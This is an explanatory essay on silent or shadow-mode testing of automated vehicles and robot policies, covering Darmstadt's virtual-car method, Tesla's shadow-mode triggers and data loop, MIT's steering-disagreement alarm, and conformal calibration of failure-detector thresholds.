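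Dismissing the collision outright would also be wrong. A driver glancing at a phone might have taken two seconds to react, and then the early braking would have caused a real crash. If the lorry had been a false reading, the software would have created that danger for no reason. The log cannot be used to determine whether a crash would have happened, because it contains no response to the virtual car.

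The same defect can hide danger. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb because the human driver isn't slowing down. The virtual car slows, which might lead a real pedestrian to cross, but the recorded one stays put. No trigger fires, so nobody reviews the run. This seems worse to me than the false collision, which an engineer would at least review.

Weber and colleagues describe a case like the false collision. Another road user, who cannot react, runs into the virtual car, and the software's behaviour is wrongly counted as dangerous until someone removes the case by hand. To avoid this, they propose replaying the recorded traffic only until the software's path differs from the human's by more than a threshold. After that, models of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would control the other road users. The recorded traffic would come from drones, because their recordings show every road user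 in an area and do not depend on one car's sensors.

In the two-car example, a model driver with a reaction time of one second stops 10 m short, and one with a reaction time of two seconds crashes. The verdict on the software therefore depends on the reaction time chosen for the model. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of these models is crucial.

### What the tests covered

In *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) tried the system on two simulated cases and one real-world case. The triggers picked out critical situations during the drive, and the researchers concluded that the method can discover unknown unsafe scenarios, meaning dangerous situations that nobody has thought to list. The three cases illustrate the method, but they cannot establish how many alarms would be false in a year of ordinary driving or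 how many dangers the index would miss.

They also propose running the system in customers' cars, where triggers matter even more, as they do in Tesla's fleet. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 12,000 km a year, would cover 1.2 billion km annually without adding any risk. But those kilometres could not be used in the Poisson calculation, which counts real crashes by a car that the software was driving.

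Wang treated coverage as a separate research question in his thesis. He used simulations and road tests to work out where the method applies, and gave it a role alongside other validation methods. The method is limited because the virtual car meets only the situations that the real driver gets into. If the driver avoids icy roads, for example, the software is not tested on ice.

In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024) ran several virtual cars with different initial states during field experiments in which pedestrians crossed a road at different levels of danger. This widened the range of situations tested in each drive and exposed unknown unsafe ones, particularly where the sensors were likely to report objects that were not there (false positives). For example, a false positive beside the real car's path may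 lie directly in front of a virtual car that started a metre to the left.

These experiments also moved the method towards city traffic, for which Weber and colleagues knew of no implementation in 2021. The work was part of VVM, a German research project that ran from 2019 to June 2023. VVM extended methods developed for motorway driving to a downtown junction, according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a publication from ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing.

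Weber and colleagues identified another limit, which adding more virtual cars does not remove. The saved scenarios are probably valid only for the software that ran during the recording. A new version would brake in different places, diverge from the human driver at different moments and save different scenes. Engineers can replay the old scenes to check whether a known fault is gone, but those scenes are of little use for finding faults the update introduced.

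### Testing one function at a time

Silent testing does not always need a virtual car. The 2024 study also tested a lane-marking detector, which finds the painted lines in a camera image. The detector can run in the background on images the real car records. Its output moves no car, real or virtual, so the test has no drift to correct and does not depend on how other drivers would react.

The difficulty shifts to knowing whether the detector is right. A human driver's steering shows roughly where the lane is but does not mark the lines in the image, so engineers need another way to measure the detector's errors. Wang and colleagues evaluated the method on adversarial images, generated from an existing dataset to provoke mistakes, and their metrics identified the detector's corner cases. This is a useful check of the metrics, but faults on a wet road at dusk may look quite different.

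A detector can also make an error that has no effect on the driving, or a small one that sends the car into the next lane. To tell the two apart, the engineers have to test the detector with the rest of the software and some version of the virtual car.

### How much driving to allow

Wachenfeld's thesis offers a rule for when a car maker should let the software drive. The rule limits the total distance that all the automated cars together may drive in a year. This limit depends on the number of accidents that society will tolerate and on a worst-case estimate of the cars' safety from test driving. In the strictest of his options, the tolerated number is the smallest increase that would be detectable in the yearly accident figures.

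Suppose, again with invented numbers, that society tolerates ten accidents a year and accepts a 5% chance of exceeding that. Under the Poisson model, the expected number of accidents must then be no more than about 6.2 a year. If the test fleet has driven 30 million km without an accident, the worst case at 95% confidence is one accident every 10 million km. The cars may therefore drive 62 million km a year in total. Their accident record then updates the estimate, which raises or lowers the limit. Wachenfeld admits that the error probabilities are arbitrary, so the rule makes the risk explicit but does not determine how much is acceptable.

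Virtual collisions are hard to include in this calculation. Even when a test driver takes over to avoid danger, nobody knows how severe the accident would have been, and Wachenfeld requires someone to analyse the event before counting it. Waymo uses simulation for this analysis. A virtual collision in VAAFO needs the same analysis, with less evidence to work from, because the software never controlled the real car and other drivers could not respond to it.

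## Tesla's customer fleet in shadow mode

Wang, Storms and Winner proposed silent tests in customers' cars, which cover far more ground than any test fleet. Tesla had announced something similar in October 2016. Every new Tesla would have the cameras and computer that the company considered sufficient for full self-driving, and the software would first run in shadow mode. Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, reported that the cars would gather data on when the software might have avoided or caused an accident. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped to show regulators a statistically significant amount of this data, after which, he said, "we can allow [the software] to take action."

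Ubergizmo, a technology news site, described the promised data as the software's false positives and false negatives. These correspond to a safety critic's false alarms and misses.

For a feature that acts only in emergencies, a log of human driving can be used to count both false alarms and misses. A false alarm is a proposal to brake hard when braking proved unnecessary, and a miss is a collision before which the software never proposed braking. Showing that the software would have avoided an accident is harder, because earlier braking might only have softened the collision, or might have caused another one from behind. Software that drives all the time is even harder to score, because it proposes a steering angle and a speed at every moment, and a disagreement with the driver is not necessarily an error.

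### Emergency braking in silence

Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the software predicts a collision, is a well-documented example. In a statement quoted by Highways Magazine, Tesla said it would calibrate the 2016 system over millions of miles of real driving before activating its features, and that new cars would temporarily lack some features. According to Consumer Reports, buyers did not get fully working emergency braking until July 2017.

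After changing the hardware again that summer, Tesla said in September 2017 that emergency braking in its newest cars was inactive and running in shadow mode, where the computer would record how the feature would have performed. Collision warnings stayed on. A spokeswoman called this calibration period standard practice at Tesla, and the company expected to activate emergency braking within six weeks.

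The following month, Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that Tesla had begun to release the feature gradually. The first release was limited to 50 mph, and an update less than two weeks later raised the limit to 90 mph. The first limit on the 2016 hardware had been 28 mph, and Electrek says Tesla took about two months to lift it.

Raising the speed limit in steps is staged autonomy on a small scale, since a needless stop at 28 mph is less dangerous than one at 90. Tesla did not say how far the cars had driven with the system running silently, how often it would have braked, or what error rate Tesla required. During the silent period the cars had no automatic emergency braking, so their drivers went without whatever protection it would have given them.

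Such a test can measure the false alarm rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the silent brakes would have fired 40 times over 10 million km, and in 30 of those cases the driver carried on and nothing happened. The rate would be about one false alarm every 330,000 km. Under the Poisson model from the Darmstadt section, the 95% range for the true rate is about 20 to 43 false alarms per 10 million km, which is narrow enough to be useful.

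Suppose the cars hit something five times over the same distance, and the feature would not have braked in three of those crashes. The miss rate is 60%, but with only five crashes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Engineers could therefore adjust the threshold until false alarms are acceptably rare, long before they know how many crashes the feature would miss. In the other ten cases the driver also braked or swerved, so engineers can't tell from the log whether the feature would have helped.

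As at Darmstadt, the results of a silent run apply only to the software version tested. In 2021 Tesla recalled cars running one software release because a communication error could cause false collision warnings or unnecessary emergency braking. Emergency braking had been active in customers' cars for years by then. Tesla did not state in its recall bulletin whether it had first run that release silently.

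### Miles that California did not count

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements each year. For the reporting year 2017, Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on public roads there, so it had no disengagements to report. In the letter, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said it had hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars testing features in shadow mode, which ran in the background "without actuating vehicle controls". The company said it could use billions of miles of driving data to compare its self-driving features with its existing Autopilot driver assistance and with how people drive.

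Tesla's letter for 2019, which Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years* reproduces in part, reported 12.2 autonomous miles, driven by one car on a single demonstration route around the company's Palo Alto headquarters. The letter also said that nearly all customers consented to running unfinished features silently, and that Tesla used these runs to see how features performed before releasing them.

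Tesla reasonably left shadow miles out of its autonomous test reports, since a person drove every one of them. As a result, the public got a disengagement count from a 12-mile demonstration but no error counts from billions of miles of shadow testing. Disengagement reports have flaws, but they at least record what happened when software was driving.

### From one silent release to the next

In a June 2021 talk at CVPR, a computer vision conference, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained how the data collection worked. Tesla was switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, so its new neural network had to estimate the position, speed and acceleration of other road users from video. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR ‘21* describe the process.

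When a Tesla follows a lorry on a dirt road, for example, the new network is already running on the car's computer, analysing the live video but issuing no commands. The car compares the new network's output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's actions.

If a lorry throws up a cloud of dust and the new network loses sight of it while the radar still detects it, a trigger for this kind of mismatch fires and the car saves a ten-second clip for Tesla to collect. Tesla had 221 triggers. Some detected contradictions, such as conflicting outputs from two cameras, and others detected situations engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances or cars with objects on the roof.

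In the data centre, larger and slower networks label the clip. They can run it backwards and forwards, so they estimate the lorry's position inside the dust from its positions before and after. Radar readings provide a check, and people correct the remaining errors. The labelled clip then joins the training data, along with similar examples. The network's mistake also becomes a unit test, a small automatic check for later versions to pass. Engineers adjust the triggers, retrain the network and send it back to the cars, where it again runs silently.

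Tesla repeated this loop seven times. Developing the triggers took four months, and the resulting dataset had one million ten-second clips and six billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. That is about 6,000 objects per clip. Shapiro, in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, gives the recording rate as 36 frames a second, which makes about 17 objects per frame, so the total presumably counts the same car once for every frame it appears in.

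The figures also show why the cars need triggers. Each clip takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, so an hour of driving stored the same way would take up 540 gigabytes. A million clips amount to about 2,800 hours, or 83,000 miles at an average of 30 mph. This is less than a ten-thousandth of the billions of miles in Tesla's letters, and the fleet drove the rest without adding to this dataset.

Shapiro, who works for Nvidia, which supplied the computer chips for training, writes that Tesla runs the network through these scenarios until it makes no mistakes. A perfect score on clips used for training is weak evidence of how the network will perform on new roads. The next silent release matters because it tests the network on situations that were not in its training clips.

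These tests work well because they concern what the network perceives. The lorry's position does not depend on what the silent network concluded, so the right answer can be worked out in hindsight. Karpathy had described a similar test to investors in 2019, in which a silent network predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in and a program checks a few seconds later whether it did. This test is closer to the limit of the method because other drivers cut in more readily when the gap is large. A policy that keeps a longer distance than the human driver would therefore face cut-ins that the log does not contain.

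Good perception also doesn't show how often the car will crash. According to Dynamically Typed, the new system had higher precision (the share of its detections that were right) and higher recall than the old one. The only crash figures are in *Tesla Vision*, one viewer's notes on the talk, which gives one crash per 5 million miles for the older system but no rate yet for the new one. The new system had covered 15 million miles, only 1.7 million of them on Autopilot.

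If the new system crashed exactly as often as the old one, it would average 0.34 crashes over 1.7 million miles and have a 71% chance of having none, so a crash-free record would have been weak evidence of its safety. Tesla was already selling cars without radar, so if the notes are right, it dropped radar based on its perception results, before it could compare crash rates.

### A silent driver or a set of triggers

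Writers use "shadow mode" for two different things at Tesla. In one account, complete driving software runs all the time and the car compares the software's decisions with the driver's. Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* described the 2016 announcement this way. McLellan (2021), in *Tesla Goes All-In on Vision...and Supercomputers*, writes that the system runs in parallel even when it is not driving and records cases where the human braked but it would not have.

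On the other account, shadow mode is mostly a way to test single networks and collect training data. Su, writing for the Chinese outlet 42HOW, quotes Zhang Hongbin, co-founder of CheRui Intelligent, as saying that the comparison with the driver is only a small part of it. Many of the 221 triggers don't involve the driver. One fires when radar detects an object the camera misses, and another when the box the software draws around an object shakes too much from frame to frame.

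The narrower account has better evidence. Tesla described both the emergency braking test and the seven rounds with the vision network as silent runs, but neither involved a complete driving policy. A perception network makes no steering or braking decisions to compare with the driver's, so the driver's behaviour can only be indirect evidence of an error, for example when the driver brakes for something the network has not reported.

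The main evidence for the broader account is Musk's 2016 promise and Tesla's letters to California. In the letters, Tesla mentions comparing self-driving features with how people drive, so it probably did some comparison. But "features" could mean anything from emergency braking to a whole policy. McLellan's description is clear, but the only source he gives is his own account of the talk. Tesla has not published how much of its driving software ran silently at once, what counted as a disagreement or how many disagreements it found.

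Zhang's argument assumed separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, but Tesla now describes its driving system as a single neural network from the cameras to the controls. A silent copy of such a network would produce a complete driving decision to compare with the driver's. That makes a full comparison easier to build than it was in 2021, although it does not show that Tesla runs one.

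Su explains why even a full comparison would be difficult to use. Drivers make mistakes, so the software may be right when the two differ. In one example, the driver coasts to save fuel while the software keeps applying the accelerator, and the car reports the difference as a problem. The disagreement might predict where a driver would take over, but it does not establish whether the driver or the software was right.

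The cause of a disagreement is also hard to find. If the silent software would brake and the driver does not, the reason may be a perception error, as in the Darmstadt tests, or a wrong prediction that someone would cut in. Engineers have to go back through the data to tell which, and Su reports that a good deal of what cars upload is useless. An error may also cause no disagreement if the software briefly loses an object and smooths over the gap. Its driving decisions then match the human's, and no trigger based on those decisions fires.

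### Choosing what to record

Karpathy thought writing triggers would be hard to automate, because a person has to recognise a problem, such as tunnels, before anyone can write a trigger for it. The 221 triggers therefore covered the kinds of difficulty Tesla's engineers had thought of.

Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, propose that the car should also take into account what the dataset already contains. They write an ordinary trigger as a function of the current data alone:

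$$T_I:\ \Omega_X\to\{\text{true},\text{false}\}.$$

Here $\Omega_X$ is the set of all possible sensor inputs. The trigger may follow a simple rule, recognise a situation such as a tunnel, or detect an error. They class shadow mode as an error trigger, since it fires on a difference between expected and observed behaviour. Their alternative also takes the existing dataset $D$ as an input and returns a score:

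$$T_D:\ D\times\Omega_X\to\mathbb{R}.$$

A simple tunnel trigger keeps firing even after the dataset has 50,000 tunnels. The second kind of trigger, which compares new data with the dataset, would give another ordinary tunnel a low score and a tunnel with a flooded floor a high one, perhaps even if nobody had written a trigger for floods. Mud on the lens might also score high, so unusual data is not always useful. The car also needs a compact description of the dataset because it cannot store the whole thing. Reis and colleagues leave the comparison of dataset quality measures to future work.

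Better clip selection improves training but makes error rates harder to estimate. If triggers save clips from moments when the network performs poorly, half the saved clips might contain an error even though errors are rare on the road. To estimate the real rate, engineers need to know how far the cars drove, how often each trigger fired and how many errors set off no trigger.

A random sample of unflagged moments would help with the last of these, but it would have to be large. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen ten-second clips that no trigger flagged and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such clips contain one. At 360 clips an hour, that rate still allows an unflagged error about every nine hours. At that rate, a commuter who drives an hour a day would meet one about every nine days, which may be acceptable for a misplaced lane marking but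 not for a missed pedestrian.

### From supervised driving to robotaxis

Tesla next let the software drive while the customer supervised. At a company event in April 2019, Stuart Bowers, then a vice president of engineering, said that Tesla's cars were making more than 100,000 automated lane changes a day on motorways. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) records him describing a version with human-gated control, in which the car changed lanes without asking for confirmation and the driver only had to oversee it.

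At the same event, Musk said he expected regulators to approve driverless Tesla taxis the following year. The company's engineers were more cautious, even with access to data from billions of shadow miles. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) reports on a California DMV memo, which records that Tesla could not say whether its rate of improvement would bring full autonomy by the end of the year.

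Supervision also affected what Tesla had to disclose. In January 2022, California's DMV was reconsidering whether the cars counted as autonomous. If they did, state law would require Tesla to report its disengagements and all crashes on public roads, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

The California DMV later ruled that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver assistance, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV reduced the penalties and gave the company 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot". Tesla did so, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. The decision concerned advertising, not whether silent testing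 had made the software safe.

Tesla moved towards driverless operation in Texas instead. Fortune (2025) reported Musk's plan to launch unsupervised driving in Austin by June 2025. The robotaxi service opened there that month with Tesla employees on board as safety monitors. According to a CEOInterviews profile, Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, said in early 2026 that the service was running with no safety driver and that Tesla aimed to extend it to the whole fleet.

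Tesla still requires an attentive driver in customers' cars, according to its web page on Autopilot. It says there that full autonomy will depend on regulators and on reliability far beyond that of human drivers, shown over "billions of miles of experience". Tesla does not specify on the page who must be driving during those miles, but this affects the crash count, because software in shadow mode causes no crashes and supervised software causes fewer than it would alone.

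Removing the safety monitor raises the same difficulty. Suppose monitored robotaxis drive 1 million km and crash twice, and the monitors intervene eight times to avoid danger. Without monitors, the cars might have crashed anywhere from two to ten times, even before counting what an unsupervised car might do after its first mistake. To narrow that range, Tesla would have to analyse each intervention, as Wachenfeld's rule requires. Shadow data from customers' cars is of limited help, because the human was already driving when each difficult situation arose.

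Crash reports can test the decision afterwards, provided Tesla also gives the distance driven with and without monitors. If human drivers had a certain type of crash once every 500,000 km, the Darmstadt calculation would require about 1.5 million km without such a crash. A modest fleet could drive that far in a few months, but it would need decades for fatal crashes, which are much rarer. Even a good record in Austin would cover only a limited area, and any help from remote staff would have to be counted too.

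Tesla has not published the false-positive and false-negative counts it promised in 2016, or any analysis showing that shadow results met a set threshold before it removed the monitors. Emergency braking is the closest example of a feature released on shadow evidence, because Tesla said it was calibrating the feature silently and then switched it on in stages. Even in that case, Tesla has not disclosed how many errors it found or how many it was prepared to accept.

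## Setting an alarm threshold from recorded human control

Tesla did not publish the error rates its silent software had to meet, but researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have set an alarm threshold for one of its systems. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) ran a second neural network beside first-generation Autopilot and chose how far the two could disagree about steering before the car alerted its driver. They treated Autopilot as a black box and used only its steering angle.

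### A second opinion on the steering

Autopilot steered the car while the second network ran in shadow mode, computing its own steering angle from forward-camera video but unable to control the wheels. Its training data came from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas. Most of that driving was straight ahead, and a network trained on all of it would have learned to favour small angles, so the team picked about 100,000 frames that balanced straight roads and bends. The network made the smallest errors when its input was the change between video frames over the past second, rather than a single frame.

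To score a disagreement, the software caps both steering angles at 10 degrees to either side, rescales them to between −1 and 1, and takes their difference 30 times a second. The score is the sum of these differences over one second, so it can be at most 60. The team set the threshold at 10, which corresponds to a steady difference of 3.3 degrees.

The researchers tested the score on 6,500 disengagements, in which either the driver took control or Autopilot gave it up. They sampled one-second windows evenly from the periods around a disengagement (five seconds before to one second after) and from the rest of the driving. A threshold of 10 gave the lowest average error, 9.6%, so the score classified 90.4% of windows correctly. In the abstract, the 90.4% is instead the share of disengagements predicted among those that human annotators had labelled challenging. The calculation in the body of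 the paper involves no such selection, so the figure is more safely read as accuracy on the sampled windows.

In ordinary driving, a much larger share of alarms would be false than this suggests. The periods around disengagements make up at most 2.6% of the 420 hours, but about half of the test windows. If the rule errs on 9.6% of windows of either kind, it would flag about 35,000 seconds near disengagements and 141,000 seconds elsewhere, so four in five flagged seconds would be false alarms. The rule would be right 90.4% of the time, while one that never predicted a disengagement would be right 97% of the time.

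A threshold on disagreement also cannot catch mistakes that both systems make. The second network learned from Autopilot's steering, so it may have picked up some of Autopilot's faults. In a separate test, Fridman and colleagues paired two image-recognition networks and assumed that a person correctly labelled every photograph the networks disagreed on, 23% of the total. The main network's error rate fell from 25.2% to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% when the person checked the same number of randomly chosen photographs. In the remaining errors, 42% of the original number, both networks gave the same wrong answer.

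The team also installed the system in a Tesla Model S with a screen that showed disagreements. The system warned the driver of several difficult situations during a rush-hour demonstration, but the researchers do not report how many warnings were false or how many such situations it missed.

### Why a takeover is a poor label for danger

Fridman and colleagues count every disengagement as a case where a person could handle the scene better than Autopilot. But 6,500 disengagements in 420 hours is about one every four minutes, and drivers do not meet danger that often. Many drivers probably took over to leave the motorway or pass a slow lorry.

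Some dangers also go unlabelled. If Autopilot drifts towards a barrier and corrects itself while the driver is looking at the radio, the recording contains no takeover, and an alarm at that moment counts as false. A nervous driver and a relaxed one would produce different labels on the same road, so a threshold fitted to their takeovers partly reflects their temperament. An alarm six seconds before a takeover also counts as false, while an alarm half a second before counts as correct, even though it leaves the driver little time to react.

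The labels change again once drivers can see the alarm. Some will take over because of it, and those takeovers will make the alarm look more accurate than it is.

In strict shadow mode, a person controls the robot from start to finish, so there are no takeovers to use as labels. Engineers need another label, such as a collision, a dropped pot or a gap that falls below a set distance.

### Ranking the known failures

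Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, show how to turn a small number of labelled failures into a threshold with a known limit on its miss rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that relies on the ranking of scores and assumes nothing about their accuracy. Luo and colleagues use a score that is low when a situation is unsafe. The explanation below reverses it to match the safety critic, whose score is high when an action is risky.

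Suppose engineers have recordings of 19 lifts that ended in a dropped pot, and the critic's score for each. They set the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores, so any score at or above it raises an alarm. If a twentieth drop resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The alarm misses that drop only if its score ranks lowest, and the chance of that is 1 in 20, or 5%.

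More generally, if engineers have $n$ unsafe cases and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score,

$$P(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

A miss rate of 1% therefore needs at least 99 unsafe cases. With 99 cases, engineers who can accept a 5% miss rate may use the fifth-lowest score instead, which makes the threshold less sensitive to one odd recording. With only 19 cases, they would have to use the lowest score, so a single drop scored at 0.01 would set the threshold at 0.01 and the alarm would sound almost constantly. Luo and colleagues' rule allows for rounding, so it needs slightly more cases, and they recommend about 30 for a 5% miss rate.

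The limit applies only to misses, so a poor critic can stay within it and still raise many false alarms. Luo and colleagues showed this with a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will hold an object. On recorded attempts with synthetic objects, the system flagged 11% of the good grasps at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate. When they replaced the network's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system flagged 90% to 95% of the good grasps.

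Having too few examples of failure has a similar effect. For alarms that depend only on the ranking, Luo and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at least $1-(n+1)\epsilon$, where $n$ is the number of unsafe cases and $\epsilon$ is the permitted miss rate. With 19 unsafe cases and a permitted miss rate of 1%, such an alarm will go off in at least 80% of safe situations.

Their driving test is closer to a shadow log. It used 20-second recordings from Boston and Singapore and counted a situation as unsafe when another road user came too close. A road user ahead counted as closer than one the same distance to the side. An existing program predicted where everyone would move, and the predicted distance served as the score. With 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration, the average miss rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the limit, and false alarms were well below 1%.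 Close approaches are common enough to supply that many cases, but crashes are not, and a threshold calibrated on close approaches carries no guarantee for crashes.

The 5% is also an average over many possible sets of 19 drops. If engineers repeated the exercise with new sets, 38% of the resulting thresholds would miss more than 5% of drops, and 14% would miss more than 10%. To be 95% confident that a single threshold misses no more than 5%, they would need 59 drops, with the threshold still set at the lowest score.

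Luo and colleagues note that a single driver may be satisfied with the average, since that driver will probably never be in more than one collision. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry, because misses can be correlated. For instance, a threshold that is too high for fog could fail in many cars on the same morning.

### When the robot starts to act

The ranking argument assumes that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Luo and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though it is weaker than assuming that all cases are independent. Failures need not be equally common in calibration and in use, because only the unsafe cases are ranked. Engineers may therefore stage extra failures, as long as the staged ones resemble the real ones.

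Operators' failures may not resemble the policy's. Suppose all 19 recorded drops came from tired operators who swung the pot too fast, and the critic scored each drop above 0.3. The policy moves slowly but lifts the pot by the rim, which scored 0.112 in the earlier example. With a threshold of 0.3, the alarm would miss every drop that began this way, even though the formula gave a miss rate of 5%. The scores may also be wrong for the policy, because a critic trained on human control scores each action as if a human will stay in control afterwards.

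A working alarm also changes the data available for recalibrating it. Luo and colleagues define an unsafe situation by what would happen without a warning, but once alarms stop the robot, nobody learns whether a flagged lift would have ended in a drop. The failures that remain are mostly ones the alarm missed. If engineers recalibrate on those alone, the lowest score falls with each round and false alarms increase. Luo and colleagues leave the effect of a warning system on its own data to future work.

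Engineers can test the assumption with failures from supervised operation. Suppose the policy drops five pots under supervision, and three of the drops score below a threshold set at the lowest of 19 operator drops. If the two groups were exchangeable, the three lowest of all 24 scores would have to belong to the policy by chance, with a probability of

$$\frac{5}{24}\times\frac{4}{23}\times\frac{3}{22}\approx0.005.$$

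The engineers should then discard the threshold. The test is much weaker at confirming that a threshold is good, because an alarm that misses 30% of the policy's drops would still have a 17% chance of catching all of the first five.

Some developers do without the guarantee for this reason. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in simulation to turn a nut with a wrench. They rejected conformal methods because friction and the way parts deform differ too much between the simulator and the real bench. In the simplest of their three failure predictors, the robot lifts the wrench and tries again when the estimated chance of success falls below 0.2. They chose this value by hand to balance persisting with an attempt against retrying. A false alarm there leads to one extra attempt, but a threshold chosen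 by hand is harder to defend when a missed failure could injure someone.

### Detectors calibrated on successful runs

For many recent failure detectors, engineers rank the scores of successful runs, which are much easier to collect than failed ones, and set the threshold near the top. This limits the chance of an alarm during a new successful run, but not the chance of missing a failure. In its simplest version, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) ranks each run by its highest score, a choice it describes as conservative. *FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold vary during the task, since scores rise and fall even in successful runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores, one for unfamiliar activity inside the policy's network and one for inconsistency between successive plans, and raises an alarm when either exceeds its threshold.

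In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show after a commanded movement. The score measures how far the actual image differs from that prediction. With 19 successful runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the rule sets the threshold at the highest score among those runs. On four tasks, two of them on a real da Vinci Research Kit, the main version using the wrist camera detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. The averages over four training runs were 93.4% and 4.7%.

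The researchers induced 230 of the 320 failures, for example by making the gripper open or blurring the image with simulated blood, so the detection rate may not hold for failures they didn't anticipate. The alarm also came about a second after the failure began, on average. The 5% limit applies to each camera separately, so a system that responds to an alarm from either camera could raise false alarms in up to 10% of good runs.

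Huang and colleagues trained the model on an operator's demonstrations but set the threshold from runs in which the policy moved the instruments. A shadow test has no such runs, because the operator controls the robot throughout. A threshold set from the operator's runs might raise alarms merely because the policy moves differently from the operator.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers calibrate the detector on successful and failed runs together. They look for a threshold that, with a chosen confidence, keeps false alarms below one limit and catches at least a set share of failures before they happen. This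 requires someone to mark when each failure began. The team annotated 3,180 episodes.

On familiar tasks, the limits on false alarms and misses both held in every run for which the method found an acceptable threshold. On tasks absent from calibration, the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of such runs, depending on the setting, compared with at most 21% for earlier detectors. The abstract also applies the 86% to misses, but the paper's more detailed list of results gives the range only for false alarms.

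*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) covers the related case where the software samples several actions and must sometimes reject them all. Its 5% limit held in 86% of repeated splits of simulated data, but the method has not yet run on a real robot. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust by adding deliberately altered scenes to training and calibration.

### Which errors a shadow log reveals

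These detectors all depend on runs with known outcomes. In a shadow log, only the operator's actions have outcomes.

| What the critic scored | Verdict | What the log contains | What engineers can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's action | Alarm | A good outcome | A false alarm, unless the operator was lucky |
| The operator's action | Pass | A failure | A miss, though such cases are rare |
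| A policy action almost identical to the operator's | Alarm or pass | The operator's outcome | The same errors as for the operator's action, for that step only |
| A different policy action | Alarm | No outcome for that action | The alarm, but not whether it was false |
| A different policy action | Pass | No outcome for that action | Nothing; finding misses takes simulation, expert review or supervised trials |
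| A long sequence of policy actions | Alarm or pass | No such sequence | Nothing; finding errors takes closed-loop simulation or supervised trials |

Counting alarms on the policy's actions is useful even when nobody knows which alarms are false, because the count indicates how often the robot would have stopped or called for help, at least in the situations a human operator leads it into.

Misses are harder to find. An expert who watches the recording with the proposed motion drawn over it can spot a reach through someone's fingers, but probably not a grip that is slightly too loose. Supervised trials produce real outcomes, but only until the supervisor steps in. A simulator can run every proposal to the end, accepted or rejected, but the results are useful only if its failures match those of the real robot.

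*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a simulator against real driving. In its invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The check requires 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, and this simulator reaches only 83%. An improved version, with 58 near misses in 2,000 situations (2.9%), passes.

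The check works for near misses because they are common. If failures are rare, the real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that also produces none will appear accurate. The simulated and real failure rates can also match when the failures themselves differ. Zhao and colleagues point out that simulated failures that never happen on the road may be tolerable, while hazards the simulator misses could be catastrophic. For setting a safety threshold, it is therefore better for the simulator to drop too many pots than too few.

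### Alarms per hour and hours without failure

A false alarm rate that looks small can still make a robot unusable. A critic that checks ten actions a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If each takes a person 30 seconds to clear, that person spends 18 minutes of every hour on them. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a false alarm rate of about 0.003% per check.

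Neighbouring checks usually resemble each other, so the 36 flags might come in a few bursts. If an operator would deal with each burst as a single event, engineers should count bursts instead of flags. They also need to state whether the false alarm rate is per run or per check. A rate of 2.5% per run, as in the surgical tests, means one interruption in 40 operations of the same kind, while 2.5% per check would mean 900 flags an hour.

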